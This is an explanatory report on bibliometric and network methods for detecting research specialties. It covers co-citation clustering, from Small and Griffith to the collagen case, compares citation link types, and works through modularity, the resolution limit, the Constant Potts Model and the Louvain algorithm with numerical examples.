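# Bibliometric and network methods for detecting new research specialties

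## What a research specialty is and what publications record of it

Bibliometrics is the quantitative study of publications, including their authors, their wording and the earlier works they cite. In the 1960s the Science Citation Index put citations into a form that computers could sort. Since then bibliometricians have used this data to look for research specialties, especially new ones that no library catalogue or university department lists yet. They collect the papers on a subject, turn them into a network, use an algorithm to divide the network into groups, and treat a group as evidence of a specialty. Whether that last step is sound depends on what a specialty is and how much of it publications record.

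A research specialty is a group of researchers who work on shared problems, use each other's results and recognise each other as colleagues. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn put the size of such a group at about a hundred people, sometimes fewer. Garfield's *Mapping the Structure of Science* cites several studies from the early 1970s, including one on sleep research, as evidence that the specialty is the basic intellectual and social unit of science.

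A discipline is larger than a specialty and includes teaching. *Disciplines, specialties, professions and discourses in knowledge organization (KO)* quotes Mattei Dogan, who applies the word "discipline" to units of both educational programmes and knowledge production. Physics has degrees, departments and textbooks, while a specialty can last for decades without any. *Scientific Disciplines, History of* dates the discipline, as the main division of science, to the nineteenth century. In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell drew disciplines as tight balls of overlapping specialties with empty space between them. Jacobs (2021) reproduces the picture in *In Defense of Disciplines*. A specialty that draws on two disciplines starts in one of those gaps, where a database's ready-made subject categories help least.

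A topic is defined by knowledge, and the people who work on it need not form a community. Havemann, Gläser and Heinz (2017), in *Memetic search for overlapping topics*, define a topic as a focus on theoretical, methodological or empirical knowledge that a number of researchers share and that gives them a common frame for posing problems and interpreting data. In their account, a topic can be any size, from one that concerns a handful of people to one that cuts across several fields. Topics overlap because a single paper usually makes several claims, which may address different topics. A small topic can even lie within two larger ones, neither of which contains the other. This overlap fits poorly with Campbell's separate balls and is a problem for any method that puts each paper into exactly one group.

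The intellectual base of a field is the body of older works that its current papers cite. The research front is the set of current papers that build on a shared intellectual base. Chen, Ibekwe-SanJuan and Hou (2010) use these definitions in *The Structure and Dynamics of Co-Citation Clusters*. They measure the gap between the two as the average publication year of the citing papers, minus the average year of the cited works, plus one. For a group of works on why scientists cite, the averages were 2000 and 1973, a gap of 28 years.

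Other authors use "research front" for nearly the opposite. Garfield, Malin and Small, in *Citation Data as Science Indicators*, mean the highly cited works, both the founding papers and their more recent follow-ups. *Bibliometric Analysis of Scientific Publications on Blockchain Research and Applications* (2025) also uses the term this way, for two or more highly cited papers that later papers often cite together. In the terms above, those papers are an intellectual base. This report's sense is closer to that of the historian Derek de Solla Price, who in 1965 looked for fronts among recent papers, according to *Quantifying the changing role of past publications* (2016). The meaning of a claim that a research front has doubled in size therefore depends on which papers the author counted.

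### Sharing a problem without being colleagues

A specialty is defined both socially and cognitively. Its members know, train and judge each other, refereeing each other's papers and hiring each other's students. They also share problems, methods and standards for what counts as a good answer.

Social network analysis, the study of ties among people, developed both the social and the cognitive features of a specialty over about twenty years. Maltseva and Batagelj (2018) recount this history in *Social Network Analysis*. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, several separate schools worked on networks, most of them unaware of the others. An international association followed in 1977, then a journal, *Social Networks*, in 1979, and a regular conference. In 1993 Norman Hummon and Kathleen Carley judged that the field had become an invisible college, an older name for an informal group of researchers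 who follow each other's work. Their evidence was both social (an active core of members, a journal, regular meetings) and cognitive (common methods, agreement on which problems were important).

In 1998, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz published a paper in *Nature* on "small worlds", networks in which a short chain of acquaintances joins almost any two people. Social network analysts had studied small worlds for decades and had formal models of them. Freeman's *Going the Wrong Way on a One-Way Street* (2008) points out that Watts and Strogatz adopted the phrase but cited none of those models. Other physicists followed, and within five years physicists had published more on small worlds than the social network community had in forty-five. Freeman's map of the citations among these papers, from around 2003, shows two camps with few citations between them.

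A search for "small world" would return work by both natural and social scientists, but the two groups were strangers to each other and wanted different kinds of explanation. Hidalgo (2015), in *Disconnected, fragmented, or united*, argues that natural scientists look for features that many networks share whatever the setting, while social scientists look for the mechanism at work in a particular one. His example is preferential attachment, the rule that a node gains links in proportion to the links it already has. A physicist can be content with the rule because it reproduces the very uneven spread of links in many real networks. A sociologist still wants to know why people attach themselves to the well connected, whether for prestige or for money.

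Physicists and social network analysts came into contact largely through the physicist Mark Newman, who read a textbook of social network analysis and took from it betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. He used it in a 2001 paper and cited Freeman's original 1977 article. Physicists and biologists adopted the measure, and their citations to that article soon far outnumbered those from social science. Yet in 2008 Freeman wrote that a great many network analysts still regarded the physicists as interlopers. Freeman was himself involved, but he wanted the newcomers made welcome, which makes his report of the resentment easier to believe.

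Physicists were using the results of social network analysts, but many of the analysts did not recognise them as colleagues. Citations are good evidence that researchers use each other's results, but much weaker evidence that they see each other as colleagues. Garfield and colleagues, while promoting citation data, conceded that none of the links bibliometricians draw between papers requires the authors to have been in contact. They thought that a dense group of papers probably has a social network behind it, but said that nobody knew how closely the two match.

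### What a record holds

Nearly every method for finding specialties starts from the few fields in a database's record of a paper. Maltseva and Batagelj reproduce the record of Mark Granovetter's classic 1973 paper on the strength of weak ties from the Web of Science, a large citation database. It gives the author as "GRANOVET.MS", the title, the journal with volume and pages, the year, an address at Johns Hopkins University and the subject "Sociology". It also lists 61 references, each shortened to a line such as "BOTT E, 1957, FAMILY SOCIAL NETWOR". Records today often add keywords and an abstract.

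Even these fields are inconsistent and incomplete. An analyst has to match "GRANOVET.MS" with other spellings of the same author's name and separate different people who share a name. A book that the database does not cover appears only in other works' reference lists, so the database lacks the book's own references. Maltseva and Batagelj looked up full descriptions of such works only if they had at least 150 citations. The Web of Science covers mainly journals, so it underrepresents research fields that publish in books or conference proceedings.

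Publication records omit much of what holds a specialty together, such as conversation, email, supervision and refereeing. Petrovich, in *Science mapping*, adds the false starts and blind alleys that authors leave out of a finished paper, and the work of laboratory technicians who are not named as authors. Granovetter's record has no field for who paid for the research. Some newer records name a funder, but not what the funder wanted. Unpublished work is also missing, including research that companies keep to themselves. *Scientific Specialties and Technical Systems* (1984) discusses a broader complaint, that the idea of a scientific specialty leaves out nonscientists and research outside universities. Its cases are nuclear waste research and the development of solar cells.

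### Nodes, links, weights and null models

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. The nodes can be papers, authors, journals or words, and each choice produces a different network from the same set of records. Citation links run from the citing paper to the cited one, whereas co-authorship links have no direction. A link can also have a weight that measures its strength, such as the number of papers two authors have written together.

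Suppose three recent papers, P, Q and R, cite four older works, A, B, C and D. P cites A, B and C; Q cites A and B; and R cites C and D, which makes seven direct citations. Bibliographic coupling links the recent papers by the number of references they share, so P and Q have a link of weight 2, P and R have one of weight 1, and Q and R have none. Co-citation links the older works by the number of papers that cite both, so A and B have a link of weight 2, while A–C, B–C and C–D each have weight 1. Coupling therefore links the members of a research front (here P, Q and R), and co-citation links the members of its intellectual base (here A to D).

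Whether a weight of 2 is high depends on how often the two works would turn up together anyway, since a work that everybody cites shares reference lists with almost everything. For this comparison analysts use a null model, a randomised version of the data without the structure they are testing for. The usual one, which Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, also adopt, keeps the total link weight of every node and otherwise places the links at random. The expected weight between two nodes $i$ and $j$ is then

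$$\frac{k_i k_j}{2W}$$

where $k_i$ is the total weight of the links at node $i$ and $W$ is the total weight in the network. In the example $W$ is 5, the works A, B and C each have a total of 3, and D has 1. The expected weight between A and B is therefore 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9, and the observed weight is 2. Between A and C the expected weight is also 0.9, but the observed weight is only 1. A and B go together more than chance would have it; A and C hardly do. Modularity, a common score for how well a network splits into groups, adds up differences of this kind.

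A null model accounts only for the patterns built into it. This null model places links one at a time, but real co-citation links are created in batches. A paper with 100 references creates 4,950 links, one for each pair of references. A single long reference list can therefore produce a dense cluster of links that looks far from random but reflects one author's reading.

### Choosing the papers

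Analysts must first decide which papers belong to the field. The rule they use is called corpus delineation, and any mistakes in it affect every later result.

The most common way to collect a specialty's papers is a keyword query. To study higher-order network science, which deals with interactions among three or more units at once, Nakajima and colleagues collected 16,530 papers whose titles or abstracts matched a set of search terms. These papers cited 136,355 works outside the collection. The researchers used only those outside works as nodes in the co-citation network, because they were studying what the field draws on from elsewhere. A founding paper that matches the query therefore cannot appear in the field's intellectual base.

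A venue list includes everything published in certain journals or conferences. It is easy to repeat and requires no guesses about vocabulary, but it misses whatever members publish elsewhere, and a new specialty may have no venue of its own. Expansion from seed papers starts with a core set and adds the works that it cites or that cite it. Lai, Vilella and colleagues (2026), in *pyBiblioNet*, a software library for such studies, call the starting papers the root set and the enlarged collection the base set. Expansion can find papers that use different words for the same thing. It also brings in unrelated work, because statistics manuals and general surveys are only one or two citations away from papers on almost any topic.

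To train a classifier, people label some papers as inside or outside the field, and a program learns from these labels to sort the rest. It can pick up combinations of words that no one would think to put in a query, but it reproduces the labellers' idea of the field, including whatever they overlooked. Hand selection by experts allows the finest judgement but is rarely feasible for fifty thousand papers.

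Most studies mix these rules. Maltseva and Batagelj searched for "social network*", where the asterisk allows any ending, then added the articles of *Social Networks* and other network journals, along with some important works chosen by hand. They warn that the search could still miss influential early papers that did not use today's terms. *Mapping the Evolution of Scientific Community Structures* used observation and interviews with research groups to correct the set of papers meant to represent a specialty.

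Precision and recall measure how well a rule collects a field's papers. Precision is the share of the collected papers that belong to the field, and recall is the share of the field's papers that the rule collects. In an invented example, 200 papers in a database belong to social network analysis, and an analyst tries a narrow query and then a broad one.

| Query | Papers found | Of these, in the specialty | Precision | Recall |
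|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social network analysis" | 100 | 90 | 90 / 100 = 90% | 90 / 200 = 45% |
| "social network*" | 400 | 160 | 160 / 400 = 40% | 160 / 200 = 80% |

The broad query retrieves 70 more relevant papers, but also 230 more irrelevant ones. The harm depends on how much the irrelevant papers cite one another. If they are scattered, they have little effect on a citation network because they link to almost nothing. But if 150 of them are marketing studies of online social networks that cite one another, they will form a dense group of their own, and the analyst may mistake them for a new branch of the specialty. In their real data, Maltseva and Batagelj found a very active group working on the social networks of animals, which had emerged since about 2010. We can tell from the query that these researchers use the phrase, but not whether they and the sociologists regard each other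 as colleagues.

The narrow query is also biased, because it disproportionately misses papers by early authors and newcomers from other fields, who use other words. This is the more serious error in a study of new specialties, because a young field has often not settled on a name.

Analysts can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the papers they collected. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of the papers that belong. Analysts usually measure instead how much of a list compiled by someone else, such as the bibliography of a review article, their selection rule recovers. Both checks depend on someone's judgment about which papers belong, and Petrovich holds that no purely objective basis for drawing such a boundary exists. In a specialty that is still forming, the members themselves may disagree about the boundary.

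## Co-citation clusters

Citations can be used to divide a whole database into specialties, without choosing each specialty's papers in advance. Henry Small, who worked for the publisher of the Science Citation Index, and Belver Griffith did this in 1974. They linked older works that later papers cited together, grouped the linked works into clusters, and interpreted the clusters as specialties. Their method became the standard for decades, although their first attempt already had many of the problems that citation clusters can have.

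### Three kinds of link

By 1973, bibliometricians had two ways to link papers besides direct citation. In 1963, M. M. Kessler, who was studying the physics literature, introduced bibliographic coupling, the number of references two papers share. *Co-citation in the scientific literature* (Small, 1973) added co-citation, the number of later papers that cite both. Irina Marshakova independently proposed the same measure that year.

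Bibliographic coupling and direct citation between two papers are fixed once both are published, because their reference lists do not change, but their co-citation count can keep rising as later papers cite them together. If authors start citing two previously unconnected lines of work together after ten years, the co-citation count rises while the coupling between the old papers stays the same. *Mapping the Structure of Science* gives this as the reason for preferring co-citation, arguing that changes in the counts come from shifts in what researchers are working on. However, co-citation takes longer to place new papers, because a paper published last month has no co-citations yet, while its references are enough to place it by coupling or direct citation.

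Small also compared the three links on ten physics papers and concluded that co-citation resembled direct citation and coupling did not. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, found in his figures that direct citation had a correlation of 0.50 with co-citation and 0.16 with coupling. Ten papers from one science are thin evidence for a choice that lasted so long, and Klavans and Boyack think computing power mattered too. Direct citation would have required clustering nearly 400,000 papers, which no computer available to Small could do. Co-citation let him discard all but the most cited works and still have a network.

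### Six papers worked through

Suppose six recent papers cite six older works. P1 cites a, b and c; P2 cites a and b; P3 cites b and c; P4 cites d, e and f; P5 cites d and e; and P6 cites c and d. Seven pairs of works are co-cited at least once.

| Pair | Papers that cite both | Co-citations |
|---|---|---|
| a–b | P1, P2 | 2 |
| b–c | P1, P3 | 2 |
| d–e | P4, P5 | 2 |
| a–c | P1 | 1 |
| c–d | P6 | 1 |
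| d–f | P4 | 1 |
| e–f | P4 | 1 |

Small and Griffith used single linkage to turn co-citation counts into clusters. The analyst sets a threshold, drops every pair below it, and puts two works in the same cluster if any chain of remaining pairs connects them. At a threshold of 2, the pairs a–b, b–c and d–e remain, so the clusters are {a, b, c} and {d, e}, and f is in neither. Only one paper cites both a and c, but they are in the same cluster because each is cited with b at least twice.

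At a threshold of 1, the pair c–d is included again and all six works fall into one cluster. The merger depends entirely on P6, which may be the first paper of a new specialty that combines the two older ones, or may cite d only for a statistical test. The co-citation count is 1 in both cases. This illustrates chaining, the known weakness of single linkage. One link is enough to join two groups, so works at opposite ends of a long chain may be unrelated.

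The clusters so far contain only older works, which form the intellectual base. To find a research front, the analyst assigns each recent paper to the cluster it cites. At the higher threshold, P1, P2 and P3 go with {a, b, c}, P4 and P5 go with {d, e}, and P6 counts half towards each.

Raw counts favour works that everybody cites, so analysts usually normalise them. Cosine normalisation divides the co-citations of two works, $c_{ij}$, by the square root of the product of their total citations, $c_i$ and $c_j$:

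$$s_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{c_i c_j}}$$

Works e and f are co-cited once. Since e has two citations and f has one, their score is 1 / √(2 × 1) = 0.71. Works c and d are also co-cited once, but they have three citations each, so their score is only 1 / √(3 × 3) = 0.33. With a cut-off of 0.5, f would join d and e, and the bridge between c and d would disappear. Because f's high score comes from a single citation, this is less of an improvement than it looks. Applying a minimum citation count first removes such cases.

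### The first map of the natural sciences

Small and Griffith started with the first quarter of the 1972 Science Citation Index, which held 93,800 papers from about 2,400 journals and their 867,600 references. They kept the 1,832 works that had at least 10 citations in that quarter. Of the 93,800 papers, 16,927 cited at least one of these works, and the other 82 per cent were excluded before clustering began.

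The 1,832 works could form about 1.7 million pairs. Only 20,414 of these, or 1.2 per cent, were co-cited at all, on average 1.78 times and at most 81 times. Small and Griffith then ran single-linkage clustering at three thresholds.

| | Threshold 3 | Threshold 6 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept | 3,067 | 791 | 213 |
| Works in those pairs | 1,310 | 594 | 193 |
| Clusters of three or more works | 44 | 47 | 18 |
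| Works in the largest cluster | 801 | 200 | 72 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 6 removes more than half of the works but increases the number of clusters. A higher threshold splits large clusters and eliminates small ones, and here the two effects nearly cancel. The number of clusters is therefore a poor estimate of the number of specialties. This is also true of newer algorithms, which use a resolution parameter in place of the threshold.

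Many of the small clusters were convincing. At threshold 3, a cluster on plate tectonics had 10 works, with 35 of the 45 possible pairs meeting the threshold. Another, on the Australia antigen, a marker of viral hepatitis, had 15 works, with 70 of the 105 possible pairs meeting it. Small and Griffith checked the content of the two main physics clusters by finding the four most common words in the titles of the papers that cited each work. In nuclear physics, "scattering" was prominent in one group of linked works, and the words shifted from nuclear reactions to fission along another chain. The words were similar for neighbouring works and different for unlinked ones. This is good evidence that the clusters have coherent subjects, but the titles come from the same papers that created the links, and they don't show who knew whom.

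The 801-work cluster, by contrast, covered most of biomedicine, and fewer than 1 per cent of its possible pairs met the threshold. Raising the threshold to 10 reduced it to 72 works, but these were still as broad as a discipline. Small and Griffith examined the 31 works in the cluster with the highest co-citation rates and found that 29 described methods, including O. H. Lowry's procedure for measuring proteins. A researcher who studies muscle and one who studies tumour viruses may both need to measure protein, and both cite Lowry alongside works from their own specialty. Single linkage then joins the two specialties through Lowry's paper.

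Small and Griffith removed the 29 methods papers and clustered the remaining 772 works at threshold 4. They got 74 clusters with much narrower subjects, such as cell junctions, human chromosomes and digitalis poisoning. They had also raised the threshold from the 3 used for the original cluster, but even a threshold of 10 had failed to break up the core, so the threshold alone cannot explain the result, and removing the methods papers was the main cause.

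This repair is hard to reconcile with the procedure's claim to objectivity. *Mapping the Structure of Science* praises co-citation clustering because papers are assigned to specialties by an algorithm rather than an expert. Here the analysts saw a cluster that did not look like a specialty, worked out why, and removed papers until the resulting pieces did. They were probably right to, since using the same protein test does not put two researchers in the same specialty. But the 74 clusters are no longer independent evidence that biomedicine consists of specialties of about that size.

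Normalising co-citation counts can also remove links to heavily cited methods papers, without anyone having to pick those papers out. Small's *Structural Dynamics of Scientific Literature* (1976) switched to the Jaccard index, which is the number of papers citing both works divided by the number citing at least one of them. Suppose a methods paper has 1,000 citations, a muscle paper has 100, and 50 papers cite both. Their Jaccard index is 50 / 1,050, or about 5 per cent. Two muscle papers with 100 citations each and 50 in common score 50 / 150, or 33 per cent. Small's cut-off of 16 per cent would keep the link between the muscle papers and drop the link to the methods paper.

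A second fault in the 1974 map came from the minimum of 10 citations. Mathematicians list few references, so hardly any mathematics qualified. As a result, the computer science cluster had links to biomedicine, chemistry and physics but none to mathematics. A single citation threshold for all of science hides fields where people cite sparingly, as well as new specialties, because they are small.

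### Collagen

Small's best-known study, from 1977, tested whether citations alone would have revealed an upheaval in research on collagen, the protein that makes up most of connective tissue. In the 1960s, collagen researchers had a reputation for dull and careful work on the protein's structure. In 1971 several groups reported procollagen, a precursor of collagen, and attention turned to how cells produce collagen.

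He clustered each year of the index from 1970 to 1974 separately, requiring at least 15 citations for a work and 11 co-citations for a pair. The 1970 cluster contained five works, all structural, and by 1971 it had lost one and gained none. In 1972 it had two separate regions, one made up of the old structural papers and the other of new papers, all from 1971, about how the body makes collagen. In 1973 the structural papers were gone. In 1974 the cluster grew from 9 works to 24 and absorbed a separate cluster on genetically distinct types of collagen.

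Small summarised the turnover with a stability index, the number of works in both years' clusters divided by the number in either. The index was 4 / 5 = 0.80 for 1970 and 1971, 0.31 for 1971 and 1972, and zero for 1971 and 1973.

At the end of 1974 he wrote to 24 researchers who had published papers citing the 1973 cluster. He asked about the recent history of their field without telling them about the citation analysis. Eleven sent full answers. All eleven named procollagen as an important advance, ten said collagen research had gone through a major change, and nine of those ten credited procollagen. Nine papers were each named by at least two respondents as the first report of an important advance, and eight of the nine had appeared in a cluster.

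The ninth, a 1972 paper on a hereditary defect of collagen, shows how arbitrarily a paper can just miss inclusion in a cluster. In 1973 it had enough citations but too few co-citations, and in 1974 it had too few citations. Five of the eleven respondents had listed hereditary defects among the main advances, but the clusters contained nothing about them.

The most interesting answers about whether a cluster is a specialty concern people. All eleven respondents named Paul Bornstein as a leading investigator, ten named Miller, and nine each named Prockop, Piez and Martin. The respondents evidently agreed on who mattered in their field, which is close to recognising each other as colleagues. *Mapping the Structure of Science* treats the eleven replies as confirmation that the specialty existed, but this claims too much because anyone who has published on collagen can answer a letter about collagen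 research. Small also drew his sample from people who cited the cluster, so the survey could not identify researchers whom the cluster had missed. Collagen was also only one case, and it included an unusually dramatic discovery. Sociologists soon ran their own test on a specialty in particle physics, in *Co-Citation Analyses of Science*.

Decades later, Stegmann (2014) repeated the analysis in *Paradigm shifts. Part I. Collagen*. He had no access to whole years of the citation index, so he first collected 4,820 collagen papers from 1969 to 1975 by subject heading and then applied the citation thresholds. With Small's thresholds he got a similar result for 1971 and 1973. Only 2 of the 15 works that qualified in either year did so in both, an index of 0.13. But the index for 1973 and 1975 was zero, and no discovery comparable to procollagen explained the drop. With looser thresholds of 10 and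 5, the index for 1971 and 1973 was 0.18, almost the same as the 0.17 for 1970 and 1972. Stegmann confirmed that something happened in the early 1970s but doubted that a low index is a reliable sign of a conceptual shift. He compared the method to a pocket lamp, useful for spotting places that deserve a closer look.

Small's 1976 study compared all the clusters of 1973 with those of 1974 and found that half of the works in the 1973 clusters were missing from the 1974 ones. Of the 1,702 clusters in 1974, 651 contained no work that had been in any cluster the year before. Small said that science must be changing very fast if these new clusters correspond to new areas of knowledge. Whether they do is very uncertain, because the new clusters had only about three works each, and a work drops out of the data when its citations fall from 15 to 14.

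### The papers that co-citation misses

Even with a full year of the index, the clusters in Small's 1976 study accounted for only about 18 per cent of that year's papers. Roughly two-thirds of the papers cited none of the highly cited works, and about half of the rest cited only highly cited works that were not in any cluster.

In 1991, Robert Braam, Henk Moed and Anthony van Raan examined how well the papers that cite a cluster represent the current work of a specialty. They compared the indexing terms and classification codes of papers within and between clusters. Boyack and Klavans (2010) recount in *Co-Citation Analysis, Bibliographic Coupling, and Direct Citation* that papers citing the same cluster tended to share a topic, and that different clusters had fairly distinct topics. However, the clusters matched specialties only loosely, and several could belong to a single specialty. Braam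 and his colleagues also used the indexing terms to look for papers on the same subjects that cited no cluster, and found that co-citation had missed many of them. The missed papers drew on recent work just as much as the others did, but were less likely to cite the works that everyone else cited.

Co-citation clusters form where many authors already cite the same work. Researchers entering a new specialty from another field cite different work, so at first they are the people the method is most likely to miss.

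Coupling also has gaps, but they differ from those of co-citation. Bo Jarneving compared the two methods in 2005 on a sample from 73,000 articles. After he applied his thresholds, coupling gave 88 clusters with 1,691 articles and co-citation gave 96 clusters with 2,094. Only 612 articles appeared in both sets, so an analyst using coupling would have described a largely different research front from one using co-citation.

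### Which link is most accurate

No agreed list of the true topics of science exists to show which description is more accurate, so Boyack and Klavans used research grants as their main standard in a 2010 comparison. They clustered 2,153,769 biomedical articles from 2004 to 2008 by each type of link, then measured how well the clusters kept together articles that acknowledged the same grant, assuming that such articles are about the same topic. They also measured how similar the wording was within each cluster. Bibliographic coupling scored slightly higher than co-citation on both measures, and direct citation scored much lower.

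Klavans and Boyack's second comparison, the 2015 study, reversed the order. They now attributed direct citation's earlier poor results to the short period covered. Direct citation uses only links between papers in the collection, and within five years few papers have had time to cite each other. They therefore extended the period to 1996–2012, which gave 48.5 million documents and 582 million links. To measure accuracy, they used papers with at least 100 references, which made up about 3 per cent of those published in 2010. Nearly half were reviews. They reasoned that such a paper brings together the literature on one topic, so its references should fall into few clusters. By this measure direct citation did best, coupling came second, and co-citation was much less accurate.

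The comparison was not quite even. Direct citation had seventeen years of data, co-citation had three and coupling had one. The standard and the clusters were also both built from citations. The long reference lists from 2010 were in the data for direct citation and coupling, but the co-citation clusters used papers from 2011 to 2013. That difference alone should have helped direct citation and coupling, the two methods that did best.

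In a third study, reported by Klavans and Boyack (2017) in *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence*, Ludo Waltman and colleagues compared the three types of link on nearly 273,000 physics papers. They judged the clusters by the similarity of the papers' text, which had not been used to form them. Direct citation, extended to include cited works outside the database, did as well as coupling, and both were much more accurate than co-citation. Co-citation's low rank therefore does not depend on using reference lists as the standard, but the order of the other two remains unsettled.

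All three standards concern topics. The grant measure comes a little closer to social ties, because articles under one grant often come from one laboratory. But none of the tests measured whether the authors in a cluster regarded each other as colleagues, which Small had at least begun to investigate for collagen research.

For large maps, direct citation is now the usual choice. Waltman and van Eck made it practical in 2012 with an algorithm that sorted about 10 million papers. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) notes that recent mapping studies have often used their approach. Direct citation needs only the citations themselves, whereas a very large database soon has too many co-citation or coupling links to compute. Klavans and Boyack write that topics built from ten years or more of direct citations are also much more stable than yearly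 co-citation clusters.

Researchers still use co-citation for what it does best, identifying which older works a field treats as belonging together. Bibliographic coupling suits very recent papers that nobody has cited yet. ISKO's encyclopedia entry *citation analysis* notes that the two methods represent different things and that neither is superior for every purpose.

Klavans and Boyack (2017) used direct citation to build a map of 91,726 topics. They had aimed for about 100,000, partly because topics of that size were easier to describe than larger ones. They also calculated roughly that 10 million publishing authors would form about 100,000 mature research communities of around a hundred members each, the size Kuhn gave for a specialty. Because they chose the target partly by assuming that topics match communities, the number of topics cannot be evidence for that match.

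## Communities in citation networks and the choice of scale

Most citation maps now come from community detection, which divides a network into groups with denser links inside them than between them. One stray link is usually not enough to join two groups, so chaining is less of a problem. Deciding how large the groups should be is harder, although for a few years a measure called modularity seemed to solve this problem.

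### Modularity

Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan proposed modularity in 2004 as a score for any division of a network into communities. It is the share of link weight inside communities minus the share that would fall there by chance:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{W_c}{W} - \left( \frac{K_c}{2W} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $W$ is the total link weight in the network, $W_c$ is the weight of the links inside community $c$, and $K_c$ is the sum of the link weights of all the nodes in $c$. The first term is the share of the network's link weight that lies inside the community. The second term is the chance that both ends of a link would lie in the community if link ends were paired at random. The community holds a fraction $K_c / 2W$ of all the ends, so this chance is $(K_c / 2W)^2$.

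In the co-citation network of the six-paper example, the seven pairs have a total weight of 10. Splitting the works into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} gives:

| Community | Weight inside | Total weight of its works | Share inside | Share expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 5 | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 | 0.50 | (11/20)² = 0.3025 | 0.1975 |
| {d, e, f} | 4 | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 0.40 | (9/20)² = 0.2025 | 0.1975 |

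The modularity is the sum of the differences, 0.395. Putting all six works in one community scores 0, and leaving f on its own, as single linkage did at a threshold of 2, scores 0.265. The analyst takes the division with the highest score without having to set a threshold or specify the number of communities, so that number looks like a property of the data.

### The resolution limit

Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that modularity has a built-in scale. One of their examples is a ring of 30 cliques, which are groups in which every node is linked to every other. Each clique has five nodes and 10 links, and a single link joins it to the next, making 330 links in all. Any sensible method should return 30 communities. But the 30 separate cliques have a modularity of 0.876, while merging neighbouring pairs into 15 communities raises it to 0.888,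 so maximising modularity gives the wrong answer.

The chance term explains this. Each clique has 22 of the network's 660 link ends, so the expected number of links between two cliques is 22 × 22 / 660 = 0.73. Neighbouring cliques have one link, more than expected, so merging them raises the score. In a ring of 20 cliques, the expected number is 22 × 22 / 440 = 1.1, so the cliques stay separate. The two rings differ only in the number of cliques. In a large enough network, a single link can therefore cause two dense groups to be merged, which was also the fault of single linkage.

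Adding thousands of papers from an unrelated field to a map of research can therefore merge two specialties whose own citations have not changed. Corpus delineation affects the boundaries between specialties as well as which papers are included.

Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, attribute the method's tendency to merge small groups to its null model, under which any node can link to any other. In a database of all science, this assumes that a paper on collagen could as easily cite one on galaxies as another on collagen. The larger the database, the fewer citations the null model predicts between any two small groups, and the more surprising a single citation between them looks.

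Fortunato and Barthélemy also showed that in a network with $L$ links, a community with fewer than about $\sqrt{2L}$ internal links may be several smaller communities merged together. The Web of Science network in *From Louvain to Leiden* by Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2019) has 9.8 million papers with an average of 21.2 links each, or about 104 million links in total, so the limit is about 14,400 internal links. At that average, a community needs at least 1,360 papers to reach the limit, even if all its links are internal. A new specialty usually has far fewer papers. Communities above the limit can also contain smaller ones, if the smaller ones have many links to each other.

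The problem affects real networks as well as artificial rings. When Fortunato and Barthélemy examined the communities in five real networks, they found that the 9 in a network of yeast genes could be split into 57, and the 10 in a social network into 21. Each smaller group had more internal links than expected by chance, which is how modularity defines a community, but the finer divisions had lower modularity scores overall.

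### A scale that the analyst sets

One response is to multiply the chance term by a resolution parameter, γ, with higher values giving more and smaller communities. The size of the network still affects the result. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, dropped the chance term altogether. Their Constant Potts Model scores a division as

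$$\sum_c \left[ W_c - \gamma \, \frac{n_c (n_c - 1)}{2} \right]$$

where $n_c$ is the number of nodes in community $c$. Each community gains its internal link weight and pays γ for every pair of nodes in it. Merging two five-node cliques joined by one link gains 1 and adds 5 × 5 = 25 new pairs, at a cost of 25γ. The merger therefore pays only if γ is below 1/25, whether the ring has 30 cliques or 30 million. In an unweighted network γ is a threshold for density: the share of possible links that exist should be above γ inside communities and below γ between them.

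In the six-paper example, the same network divides into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} when γ is 0.5. At 1.2, f splits off into its own community, and at 0.05 all six papers form one community.

Traag and colleagues call a method resolution-limit-free if it finds the same communities again when applied to any subset of them alone. They proved that the Constant Potts Model has this property. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) argues that the definition is too weak, since a method that groups everything that is connected, even indirectly, into one community also satisfies it. The property is valuable because it makes results independent of the surrounding database, but it does not ensure that they are correct. The analyst still has to choose the resolution parameter γ. In *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues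 studied an earlier model with such a parameter and knew of no principle for choosing it. They also doubted that any single criterion for a whole network could find all its communities if their sizes vary widely.

A single density threshold for all of science would also break mathematics, which has short reference lists, into smaller pieces than biomedicine. Bibliometricians therefore usually weight each citation link by how many links its two papers have. Sjögårde and Ahlgren (2023), in *Normalization of direct citations in publication-level networks*, show that this can put a paper in the wrong cluster. In their example, a paper had 51 citation links, 12 of them to a single cluster, but the algorithm put it in a different cluster where it had only one link. The paper at the other end of that link had four links in all, so the usual formula gave the link a weight of (1/4 + 1/51) / 2 = 0.13,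 about four times the weight of the first paper's next strongest link. Sjögårde and Ahlgren recommend using a geometric mean instead, which reduces this weight to 0.07.

### Louvain and Leiden

No computer can score every possible division of a large network, so analysts use shortcuts. The best known is the Louvain algorithm of 2008, which repeats two steps. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, 2023) describes them, and the six-paper example is small enough to show both.

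At the start, every work is its own community. Louvain takes the works one at a time, in random order, and moves each to the neighbouring community that raises modularity most. Suppose the order is alphabetical. Work a could join b, which raises modularity by 0.14, or c, which raises it by 0.04, so it joins b. Work b stays where it is. Work c joins a and b, which raises modularity by 0.16, because joining d would raise it by only 0.02. Then d joins e, f joins them both, and no work moves in a second round. Louvain then turns each community into a single node and starts again on the smaller network. The smaller network here has two nodes with one link between them, and merging them would lower modularity from 0.395 to 0, so the algorithm stops. A large network may take several such passes, each with fewer and larger communities than the last.

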